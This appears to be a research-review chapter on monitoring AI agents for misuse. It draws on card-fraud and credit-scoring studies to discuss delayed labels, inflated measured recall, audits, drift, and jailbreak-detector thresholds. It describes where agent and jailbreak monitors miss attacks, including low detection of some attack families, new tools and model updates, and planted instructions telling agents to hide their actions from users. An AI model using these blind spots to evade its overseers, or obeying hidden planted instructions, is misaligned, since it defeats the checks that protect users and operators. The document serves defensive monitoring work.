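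Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how easily attackers can replace accounts. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, which it says used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after a ban. Another operator returned within days of being banned and later used new identities. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together. It can also require users to verify their identity.

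The September report describes an app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas posed as people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

An account can also have more than one user. Anthropic traced one suspicious account's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Magnet would have combined all their sessions into one record and might have flagged an attack that no customer was attempting.

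Attackers who use a new account for each conversation can still be caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about a small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI found and banned the group of accounts. It credits a large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse but does not say which signal linked them. The conversations may have been easier to link than refund claims because they all concerned the same program. The same report describes two influence operations whose operators tried to return after bans.

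Sometimes the first clue comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a lead from WhatsApp started OpenAI's investigation of scammers in Cambodia. Evidence of a link can also be inconclusive. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a social-media account from one operation had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier one, but OpenAI considered this insufficient to prove a connection. Operators in the report's other campaign had written about separating their accounts' activity so that social networks would not notice the coordination.

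These reports show that linking accounts can expose large campaigns. Readers cannot calculate the method's recall or precision from them, because the companies describe only the campaigns they found and do not say how many innocent accounts they linked by mistake.

### What linking costs in privacy

To link sessions, an operator has to keep records longer and connect them to a person, a device or a payment card. It has to do this for all users because it does not know in advance which records will matter. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires some data retention, and describes a platform that hid its requests by using a service that stores no conversations. But many honest customers choose such services to protect confidential work.

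A false alarm also exposes more private conversations when an analyst reviews a user's whole history. In the example with security testers, the three-alert rule flags about 8,060 harmless people. Analysts would have to read about 161,000 of these people's private conversations to find 965 attackers.

Linking conversations can identify people who never gave their names. In the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic used details of the requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers. The September investigation also exposed bystanders' information. Anthropic says several AI companies had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. Many of those customers had no way of knowing Anthropic would receive their messages.

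An operator can reduce the exposure by storing less. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a card-payment system that uses a secret key to convert each device's details into a code. It keeps only the code and the number of confirmed fraudulent and legitimate payments. Banks could share these codes and counts without exchanging customer data, so that a device used for fraud at one bank would raise the fraud score at another. In a simulation that divided one set of payments among several imaginary banks, sharing worked as well as having a single bank hold the full history. However, the codes are not fully anonymous, because banks must be able to use them to recognize the same device again.

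Magnet's records are also compact, with one digit per component instead of the text of a conversation. But a note that someone has obtained three of the four parts of an attack is sensitive, especially if it is wrong. An analyst would need the original conversations to check it, so deleting them early protects users' privacy but makes it harder to clear someone the monitor wrongly flagged.

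## Labels that arrive late or never

An agent's operator needs labelled sessions to train a monitor, and recent ones to check whether it still works. Banks get some labels from investigators within days and others later, when cardholders dispute payments. An agent's operator can also employ analysts, but often has no one who would report attacks the way cardholders report payments they didn't make.

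### From a payment to a label

Suppose a thief buys a €300 phone online with a stolen card number. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a payment company's system handles such purchases. Automatic checks cover basics such as the card's status and spending limit, and a few strict rules block plainly fraudulent payments. This purchase passes both, so the company authorizes it. Further rules and a classifier then compare it with the cardholder's habits and give it a score. If the score is among the day's highest, an investigator calls the cardholder, who denies buying the phone. The investigator labels the payment as fraud, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels.

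If the score is lower, the payment has no label until the cardholder notices and disputes it. How long that takes depends on how often the cardholder reads their statements, and the paperwork adds more time. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company counts it as genuine.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measures the delay between the first fraud on a card and the blocking of that card in a working fraud-detection system. Only about 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. These figures leave out cards on which nobody ever noticed the fraud, so labels are slower and less complete than the figures suggest.

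Waiting also brings new evidence. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment, and about 70% had at least three. A first purchase abroad may look suspicious until several more in the same area suggest that the cardholder is on holiday. Nguyen and colleagues compared two neural networks on more than 30 million payments. The one that used both earlier and later payments detected fraud better than the one that used only earlier ones. An agent's operator could similarly rescore last week's refund when the same customer reports a second missing parcel.

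Late labels can make a monitor look less precise than it is. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of fraud rings on an online platform, the detector flagged many accounts that were not yet on the list of known fraudsters, and the platform later banned them in connection with other fraud cases. A precision calculation on the day of the alerts would have counted these accounts as false alarms. The study also attributes a later surplus of flagged users to missing labels, which is plausible, but some of those users may have been innocent.

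### Missed attacks that count as harmless

In card fraud detection, investigators mostly check the payments that the classifier flags, and their verdicts train the next classifier. A fraudulent payment that the current classifier misses gets the right label only if the cardholder complains. Otherwise it enters the training data as a genuine payment.

The same loop distorts an agent monitor's measured recall. Suppose 1,000 of an operator's million monthly sessions are attacks. The monitor flags 600 of them, and analysts confirm them all. Someone reports 100 of the 400 it missed, and the operator eventually files the other 300 as harmless. The records then contain 700 attacks, of which the monitor caught 600, so its measured recall is 86% even though its true recall is 60%.

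If r is the true recall and c is the share of missed attacks that somebody reports, then

measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r)c).

| Missed attacks reported | Measured, if true recall is 60% | Measured, if true recall is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 40% |
| 25% | 86% | 73% |
| 5% | 97% | 93% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If attackers change their methods and true recall falls from 60% to 40%, an operator that learns of 5% of missed attacks sees measured recall drop by only four points. Confirmed attacks also fall, from 600 to 400 a month, but the operator could easily take this as good news. Reporting delays inflate measured recall further. If the monitor catches 600 attacks and 100 missed ones will eventually be reported, but only 20 of those reports have arrived after a week, measured recall is 600/620, or 97%, instead of 600/700, or 86%.

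The 300 mislabeled attacks are a tiny fraction of the sessions filed as harmless, but they are 30% of all attacks, and probably the ones a new version of the monitor would have learned most from.

An operator can try using the monitor's own scores in place of missing labels. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) count each unlabelled case by its estimated probability, so a session with a 20% chance of being an attack counts as a fifth of an attack until its label arrives. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of such sessions are attacks. In their tests, the correction recovered the true recall on some real datasets but only partly repaired precision. If an attacker finds wording that the monitor scores at 0.1%, attacks using it would add almost nothing to the estimated number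 of missed attacks.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, makes the same objection to estimates based on a model's confidence, which tend to be too high after fraud has changed. Solozobov also simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for labels on about 590,000 online payments. Checks that needed no labels detected every change in the payments' measured features, but none of the changes that altered only which payments were fraudulent. Fraudsters who imitate honest customers are trying to produce this second kind of change.

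### Separate classifiers for recent alerts and settled cases

Investigators' verdicts are recent but cover only a few payments, all of which the classifier had already flagged as risky. Settled cases, whose waiting period is over, cover all payments but are older. If a bank trains one classifier on both, the settled cases greatly outnumber the verdicts.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train two classifiers. One learns only from the last 15 days of investigators' verdicts, and the other from eight days of settled payments, the newest of which are a week old. Each is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. Because fraud is so rare, each tree sees all the frauds in its training set but only a random selection of the genuine payments. The final score is

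α × (score from verdicts) + (1 − α) × (score from settled cases),

with α set to 0.5. A payment that gets 0.9 from one classifier and 0.5 from the other scores 0.7. Since only scores close to 1 lead to an alert, a payment usually has to look risky to both.

The researchers replayed more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after exactly seven days. On the larger of their two datasets, with 54 million payments from 2014 and 2015, the results were:

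| Training data | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and settled cases, separate classifiers | 37% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 32% | 0.87 |
| All payments from the past week, with instant labels | 30% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and settled cases, one classifier | 25% | 0.91 |
| Settled cases only | 25% | 0.94 |

Separating the two kinds of label raised precision from 25% to 37% without any extra investigation. The classifier with instant labels, which no bank could have in practice, ranked payments best overall but found fewer fraudulent cards among the 100 it selected than the classifier trained on verdicts alone. The instant-label classifier trained mostly on ordinary payments, whereas the verdicts concern the difficult cases near the top of the ranking.

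The researchers gained little over an α of 0.5, even when they picked the best value for each day in hindsight. Adding investigators helped more. On the 2013 data, with a 15-day delay, checking 300 cards a day instead of 100 raised precision from 40% to 48% of the highest value possible.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to cases that had little chance of selection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the verdicts, using a random forest that accepts weights, and precision was 26% instead of 32%. The payments most likely to be fraudulent are the most likely to be checked, so the correction reduced the influence of the most useful examples.

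The settled cases reveal some missed frauds only because cardholders dispute them. Without disputes, the only known attacks among an agent's settled sessions would be those the monitor had flagged. The second classifier could still learn what ordinary sessions look like, but nothing about the attacks the monitor missed.

### Random audits

An operator can look for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of sessions, whatever their scores. In the example with 400 missed attacks in a million sessions, analysts who read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions would find two missed attacks on average. About one time in seven they would find none and might conclude that recall was 100%. If they found five, they would estimate 1,000 missed attacks and a recall of 38%. To reduce the typical error to about a fifth of the estimate, they would need to find about 25 missed attacks, which would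 take more than 60,000 reviews.

The operator could find more missed attacks by sampling high-scoring sessions more heavily. Suppose 300 of the missed attacks are among the 50,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. Reviewing 4,000 of those sessions would uncover about 24 attacks. The other 1,000 reviews, spread over the remaining 950,000 sessions, would probably uncover none of the 100 attacks there. The operator would get a good estimate of the number of high-scoring missed attacks, but almost no information about the low-scoring ones.

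*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses random audits to decide when a bank may let a model approve payments without human review. The bank sets a limit on the share of fraud among these payments, such as 2%. A program calculates an upper bound on the fraud rate from the audits whose labels have arrived. It then adds an allowance for change since the audits, equal to their average age multiplied by the fastest daily rise in fraud that the bank considers possible. The model may approve payments automatically only if the total is within the limit.

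In one example, 6,643 audits found 85 frauds, or 1.28%, and the upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%. With no allowance for change, the program let the model approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. But the audits were 15.2 days old on average. If the bank had allowed for fraud rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, that would have raised the bound to 2.06%, and the program would have rejected this approval threshold.

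Audits also take up reviewer time that automation is supposed to free. In Deng's simulations on the same set of payments, auditing 5% of them left people with 27% of all payments to review, because evidence was scarce and fewer payments qualified for automatic approval. The workload fell to 23% at a 10% audit rate but rose to 38% at a 30% rate. Longer delays made the evidence scarcer and older. On Bitcoin transactions, a delay of seven time steps cut the automated share from 75% to 42%.

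Deng also proves that audits of past payments cannot establish the current fraud rate without an assumption about change. A bank could have seen exactly the same payments and labels whether the payments it has just approved are all genuine or all fraudulent, so no calculation from that data can distinguish the two cases. A bank may have a reasonable idea of how fast its customers' habits change, but attackers choose when to change theirs, so any assumed maximum rate of change is hard to defend.

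Audits must also produce correct labels. Deng took the labels from public datasets, but an analyst who reads only the polite conversation behind a false refund claim may well label the claim harmless.

### Choosing cases for what they teach

Active learning means choosing the cases whose labels should improve a model most, often those the model is unsure about. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested it on 12 million card payments from 60 days, with 100 checks a day. Under the standard policy, investigators check the 100 riskiest payments. The alternatives use five of those checks on other payments, such as random ones or ones with scores near 0.5.

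None of these alternatives beat the standard policy, and random checks made precision significantly worse. This is largely because fraud is rare. Only 0.35% of the cards with scores near 0.5 were fraudulent, so five checks a day would find about one fraud in the 60 days.

A method that required no extra checks worked better. Investigators still checked the 100 riskiest payments, and the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data, labeled as genuine. With fraud at about 0.2%, only around two of those 1,000 labels would be wrong. Adding these payments raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.8%, presumably because the classifier was trained on more ordinary payments and not just suspicious ones.

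Carcillo and colleagues measured success by the precision of the next alerts, so an exploratory check got little credit for revealing a new kind of fraud that might have spread months later. Earlier research they discuss found random checks more useful for noticing changes far from the cases a model is unsure about. An operator could therefore reserve a small share of its reviews for randomly chosen sessions, even if this lowers precision in the short run. Adding unchecked sessions to the training data as harmless may improve training, but these labels can't be used to measure recall because they assume that the monitor missed nothing among those sessions.

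### Outcomes that never happened

Lenders eventually learn whether the people they lent to repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have. Testing a credit score only on accepted applicants makes the score look better than it is, because the riskiest applicants are missing.

Reject inference guesses the missing outcomes of refused applications. The simplest method treats the current model's predictions as actual outcomes, which copies its errors into the next model. Another method, parcelling, groups refused applicants by score. If 10% of accepted applicants in a group defaulted, the lender might assume 15% for the refused ones and label 15 of every 100 as defaulters. The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the lender estimates that rate.

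In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such guesses because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They developed a more cautious method that guesses outcomes for only some of the refused applicants, but concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a credit score. They gained more by estimating the score's performance more realistically. To do this, they used prior knowledge to draw plausible outcomes for refused applicants many times, and measured performance on accepted and refused applicants together. Using these estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

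For agents, the closest equivalent of a refused loan is a session that the monitor stops. If the monitor prevents an agent from reading a page with a planted instruction, the operator does not learn whether the agent would have obeyed. The operator could let a random few of the flagged €46 refunds through and follow up on them later, much as the lender did with its random loans, but it could hardly do the same with a change to a large supplier's bank account.

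Sessions that the monitor lets through are harder for an operator to label than accepted loans are for a lender. Missed repayments appear in the lender's own accounts, but a successful manipulation may leave no trace that anyone would check.

### Who would complain about an agent?

Cardholders can see a list of their payments and have money to recover. The position of people affected by a manipulated agent varies with the attack:

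| Attack | Who might notice | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a missing parcel | The retailer | The courier's delivery record |
| Small payment to a scam site | The user | A card statement |
| Changed bank details for a supplier | The supplier | An invoice that stays unpaid |
| Private file sent to a stranger | Perhaps nobody | The log of sent emails |
| Planted instruction that the agent ignored | Nobody | The session's trace |

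The customer who lied about the parcel is the only person outside the company who knows about the fraud, and has no reason to report it. In a planted-text attack, the user may see only the agent's final reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines attacks in which the agent obeys a planted instruction and its final reply doesn't reveal this. Such attacks succeeded against all four models tested, and whether they stayed hidden depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task afterwards. The tests covered only single requests to agents that did not show users their reasoning, so some real users might notice more, especially in a longer conversation.

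Some attackers also plant text that tells the agent to act without informing the user, as some contestants did in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Operators therefore cannot treat a user's satisfaction as evidence that a session was harmless.

Receipts could let users report an agent's unwanted actions, much as cardholders dispute charges. After each session, the email or payment software would list what the agent had done, such as "sent contract.pdf to a new contact", with a button to report each unwanted action. The list should come directly from that software, because a manipulated agent could leave the harmful action out of its own summary. Many users would ignore the receipts, so the absence of a report would still be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. But a report could arrive within minutes and would identify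 the exact action.

When a customer lies, the retailer has to raise the dispute itself, for example by automatically comparing every refund with the courier's record a few days later. Including refunds that the monitor did not flag would keep the labels from depending on the monitor's choices. This would cost much less than paying analysts to read random conversations, but it would miss any lie that the courier's record cannot disprove.

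Card disputes may reveal some payments by manipulated agents, but cardholders complain to their banks, and the agent's operator may never hear of it. The scam site that Zscaler found would also produce few disputes, because a cardholder could easily overlook a charge of a few dollars, and cryptocurrency has no dispute procedure like the one for cards.

Legal duties to report incidents fill little of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The deadline speeds up reports of known breaches but produces no labels for undiscovered attacks. Public incident registers can also be wrong, as the OECD's entry on Zscaler's sandbox payments showed.

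### Labels from a language model

A language model could label every session on the day it happens, without waiting for a complaint. This can work when the session text contains the answer. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, a language model decided whether an attack was visible in the agent's reply, and its decisions agreed well with those of human reviewers. But a model can't determine from the text what happened outside the session, such as whether a parcel arrived.

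Even when the text is sufficient, the labels help only if the judge catches attacks that the monitor missed. In the example with 1,000 attacks, suppose the judge reads all the unflagged sessions and finds 280 of the 400 missed attacks. Measured recall would be 600/880, or 68%, fairly close to the true 60%. If the judge had the same weaknesses as the monitor and found only 40, measured recall would be 94%, and an operator could not tell from the judge's labels alone that this figure was wrong.

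False alarms instead make the recall estimate too low. If the judge found the 280 attacks but also mislabelled 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it would add about 1,000 attacks that never happened, and measured recall would drop to 32%. People would have to check all of the roughly 1,280 sessions the judge flagged each month before the operator used them as labels.

Even if the judge is a different model from the monitor, it may make the same errors, so it should also have different evidence, such as delivery records, the log of sent emails and users' responses to receipts. It should not see the monitor's score, which could influence its verdict.

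The operator can measure the judge's false alarms by having people check the sessions it labels as attacks. The judge's misses are much harder to measure because they are scattered among nearly a million sessions that both the monitor and the judge classified as harmless. Finding them would again require people to review tens of thousands of randomly chosen sessions.

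## Changes in ordinary traffic

A monitor's precision can fall because ordinary traffic grew, even if attackers did nothing new. Suppose the labels show that precision fell from 15% in November to 8% in December. In the example with a million sessions a day, holiday shoppers might have doubled the number of harmless sessions while the 1,000 attacks continued as before. The monitor would still catch 900 attacks, but it would raise 9,990 false alerts instead of 4,995, lowering its precision to 8%.

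*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes similar changes in online shopping, where a promotion or a new product can abruptly change what honest customers do. The traffic that an agent's monitor checks also changes when operators give the agent new tools or replace the model behind it.

### Inputs, base rates and meanings

A retailer that starts selling furniture changes the inputs (what sessions look like). In the hand-scored profile of a refund agent, the refund amount adds one point for every €15 above €40, so an honest €130 refund for a chair reaches the alert threshold of 6 through its amount alone.

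The December rush lowers the base rate of attacks from 0.1% to 0.05%. Recall, the false-positive rate and the AUROC all stay the same, so running the monitor on its old test set would not reveal the change. The monitor's probabilities are now too high, since a session with a 20% chance of being an attack in November has an 11% chance in December. But the monitor still ranks sessions in the right order, so the operator can correct the probabilities without retraining it.

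A change in meaning is harder to repair. If a retailer never approves refunds by phone, a customer who claims to have phone approval is almost certainly lying or confused. Once the retailer opens a phone line that can approve refunds, most such claims are true, but the monitor still gives them high scores. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending. A credit score may treat several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry without becoming riskier.

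Mao and colleagues call drift "real" if it changes the probability that a given input is fraudulent and "virtual" if it does not. They cite earlier work, including *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance* by Kelly, Hand and Adams (1999). Virtual drift can still cause errors. Even if €130 refunds are no more likely to be fraudulent than before, the monitor may have learned from too few of them to score them well.

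### Five years of bank loans

Lenders' models have become less accurate under these conditions. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, studied 92,258 two-year personal loans that a major British bank made between 1993 and 1997, about 9% of which went bad. A classifier built on data from just before this period made more mistakes over time, although nobody had changed it.

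Hand also compared a simple linear classifier with a decision tree, which can model finer patterns. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could first have used the tree at about that point, because it took two years to learn how the first 5,000 loans turned out. Hand argues that the broad differences between good and bad borrowers tend to last, while the finer ones that a complex model also captures are more likely to have changed before anyone can use them. An operator who can check refunds against delivery records within a week would lose less of a complex model's advantage.

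*Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring* (Kelly, 1998) examined the same loans in more detail. The share of borrowers repaying by direct debit jumped from 94% to more than 99% at the start of 1995, probably because the bank changed its policy. The share of bad loans rose from 6.4% in 1993 to 11.7% in 1995. Kelly built one scorecard from each year's loans and tracked how well it performed on later loans.

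The scorecards' ability to rank borrowers barely declined. Their monthly results swung widely, equivalent to AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.80, but all four rose and fell together, and the newer scorecards did not consistently beat the older ones. But when Kelly used a cut-off that classified the riskiest 20% of borrowers as bad, the error rates of the two oldest scorecards rose over time. Adding each new loan to a model's training data did not reliably improve its ranking, though the model caught more of the bad loans.

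Random variation in monthly results can easily look like decay. In Kelly's simulation, with 2,000 borrowers a month and no drift, the monthly results varied about 85% as much as in the real data. An operator who tests a monitor only once, in a bad month, might replace it unnecessarily.

An agent's traffic can change more suddenly than lending patterns usually do. Most of the trends in Kelly's data took months or years, but an operator can add six tools to an agent in an afternoon.

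### Measuring a shift without labels

Changes in inputs are visible before any labels arrive. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) compared every pair of days across 92 days of Belgian card payments made in shops. For each pair, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which day other payments came from. If it could not, the two days were alike.

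The days fell into four groups: ordinary working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays. Much of the shift was therefore cyclical rather than lasting. An operator who compares a Sunday with the previous Thursday may mistake the usual weekend change for drift.

Knowing the type of day helped fraud detection only a little. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, but lowered it in two of the five test weeks.

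An operator could train a similar classifier to tell this month's sessions from last month's. A classifier trained on free text might succeed just by spotting a date or the name of a new product, so the operator should give it only the features that the monitor uses.

Lenders more often use the population stability index. They divide cases into groups and compare each group's current share, P, with its share when they built the model, q:

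index = Σ (P − q) ln(P / q).

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Here is an invented example for a retailer's agent:

| Type of session | Share before, q | Share now, P | (P − q) ln(P / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an order | 75% | 65% | 0.014 |
| Refund to the original card | 24.9% | 34.6% | 0.032 |
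| Refund to a new account | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.050 |

The index is 0.050, half the 0.1 that would count as even a small change. Yet refunds to new accounts, the riskiest type, have risen from 1,000 to 4,000 per million sessions. They would have to reach 3% of all sessions, about thirty times their original level, to push the index to 0.1 by themselves. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*, notes that the index doesn't account for how risky each group is. It would also be the same whether the extra 3,000 refunds went to thieves or to honest customers whose bank had closed.

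Du Pisanie and colleagues review an alternative that measures the largest relative change in any group, |P − q| / q. In the example, the change is 39% for refunds to the original card and 300% for refunds to a new account, so the dangerous row stands out. However, very small groups can trigger an alert too easily.

Statistical tests have the opposite fault to the index, because with large samples they can flag changes too small to matter. If a lender had 100,000 customers in each period and the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test would reject the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would care. The index also fails when a group is new. If an agent calls a tool that did not exist before, q is zero and the index is infinite, however rarely the agent uses the tool.

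None of these measures can detect a change in meaning. If the same number of customers claim phone approval after the phone line opens, every share stays the same and the index is zero.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

An operator launching an agent has no traffic of its own yet, so it may choose a detection threshold using a public collection of harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds work on prompts from real users, using detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. One of these detectors, MTK, compares a prompt at each of the model's layers with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.

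The researchers set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 instructions from a curated collection called Dolly. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts that people had sent to chatbots, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. When the researchers set the threshold with equally small sets of real prompts, the false-positive rates were lower, so the main cause was the kind of prompt. Dolly's instructions scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low.

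Other detectors had the same problem. On a second collection of real prompts, thresholds from Dolly exceeded the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

Recalibrating on about 1,000 real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But a higher threshold also catches fewer attacks. For a simple linear probe, average detection across twelve jailbreak families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates were high partly because the probe was flagging too many prompts of every kind.

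After recalibration, MTK still missed nearly all of some attack families:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a disruptive string of text) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
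| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

These gaps don't show up in the AUROC. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA on Llama-3 but caught only one attack in 500. On Llama-2, many SAA attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have increased detection from 11.4% to 100% while raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. Operators with heavy traffic would instead need to raise the threshold to reduce false positives. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

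Tehabsim and colleagues tried to improve MTK's detection of SAA by replacing 200 of its malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the replacement reduced detection of SAA and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of one attack should therefore retest the monitor on all the others.

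These were single prompts sent to fairly small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to agents. All the attacks had been published before, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors.

Moving the threshold does little when harmless sessions score as high as attacks. Of the 14 false alarms that Pinjari and Saint-Germain examined in DriftNet's test results, 12 had an attack probability above 0.99. Most came from browsing and coding. DriftNet gives high attack scores to visits to websites outside the user's known domains, and to some routine security patches and clean-up commands. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports near-certain injection scores for harmless text that contains security vocabulary. If an operator gives an email assistant a web browser, such sessions could suddenly go from rare to common.

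### Tools the monitor has never seen

Abbasi and colleagues measured how new tools affect the trained detectors from their study of rare attacks. They hid a growing share of tool names at test time, left the rest of the traces unchanged, and kept each detector's original threshold.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
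|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of tool calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The behaviour features, such as trace length, do not depend on tool names. When all tools were known, the sequence detector was the best of the three and the behaviour-only detector was the worst. The ranking began to reverse when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools, and was fully reversed when all of them did. An operator who chose the detector with the best test score could therefore have the worst one after a large update.

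The cause is that the sequence detector represents every unknown tool by the same token, which never appeared in its training data, so the detector never learned how to handle it. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, such as banking, together with its tools, harmless traces scored about 6.5 higher on the log-odds scale than those in the training data. A shift of that size raises a 1% probability of attack to 87%.

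As a simple remedy, the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the unknown token during training. The sequence detector then kept an AUROC of 0.794 with no known tools, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. With all tools known, it did no worse than before.

This does not solve every threshold problem. The researchers also rebuilt DriftNet's design, which reads a description of each step and so has no untrained token. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains but 4.6% to 10.6% on three held-out ones. Its recall on held-out banking traces was only 34.5%. Resetting thresholds using 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain restored roughly the intended number of alerts for some detectors, but could not improve how detectors ranked the traces. The recall of the sequence detector trained without the remedy fell to between 12% and 27%.

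Detectors did worse when the whole benchmark changed. Those trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the new traces contained usable signals. The word-based detector scored highest, but it benefited from another quirk of the test data. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised traces and in none of the harmless ones.

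AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor that checks whether an agent is still serving its user, needed no training on either benchmark and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama. This suggests that its check applies more widely than the patterns the other detectors learned. Hiding all tool names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765, so it still depends on meaningful names.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, methods of producing traces and definitions of compromise, so the experiment cannot show which difference made the trained detectors fail. Hiding every tool is also an extreme test. When Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo, the behaviour-only detector did not consistently outperform the one that also used tool counts. Adding one tool to an existing twenty should have a much smaller effect.

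### A new model behind the same agent

Replacing an agent's language model can change its traces even if users and tools stay the same. *RAISED* (2026) describes an agent that had to complete an authorized password change. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and finished the job. After it was trained to resist planted instructions, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. A monitor that had learned the old sequence of calls might flag this harmless session as unusual, so making the agent more secure could increase false alerts.

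Probes face an additional problem because they depend on how one version of a model represents text internally, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. Further training can change those representations, and so can quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. After either change, the probe on Beam could receive a different set of 5,120 numbers for the same conversation.

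Before an update, the provider can run recorded harmless sessions through both versions of the model and compare the probe's scores. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the model. This test does not work for a monitor that reads only text, which would give each recording the same score both times. The operator needs new sessions for such a monitor and can get them, for instance, by having the updated agent repeat past tasks in a sandbox.

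## Attackers who adapt, and what retraining restores

Holiday rushes and new tools change an agent's traffic whether or not a monitor is running, but attackers change theirs in response to the monitor. If a false story about a missing parcel stops producing refunds, they try others until one works. Retraining can let the monitor detect the new story, but by then the attackers may have switched to another.

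### A game with a price for every move

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this contest as a game. The defender trains a classifier and fixes it. The attacker then looks for changes that would bring a malicious item's score below the threshold. The changes have a total cost, W, and getting the item through brings a gain, ΔU. The attacker finds the cheapest changes that would work, and makes them only if

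W < ΔU.

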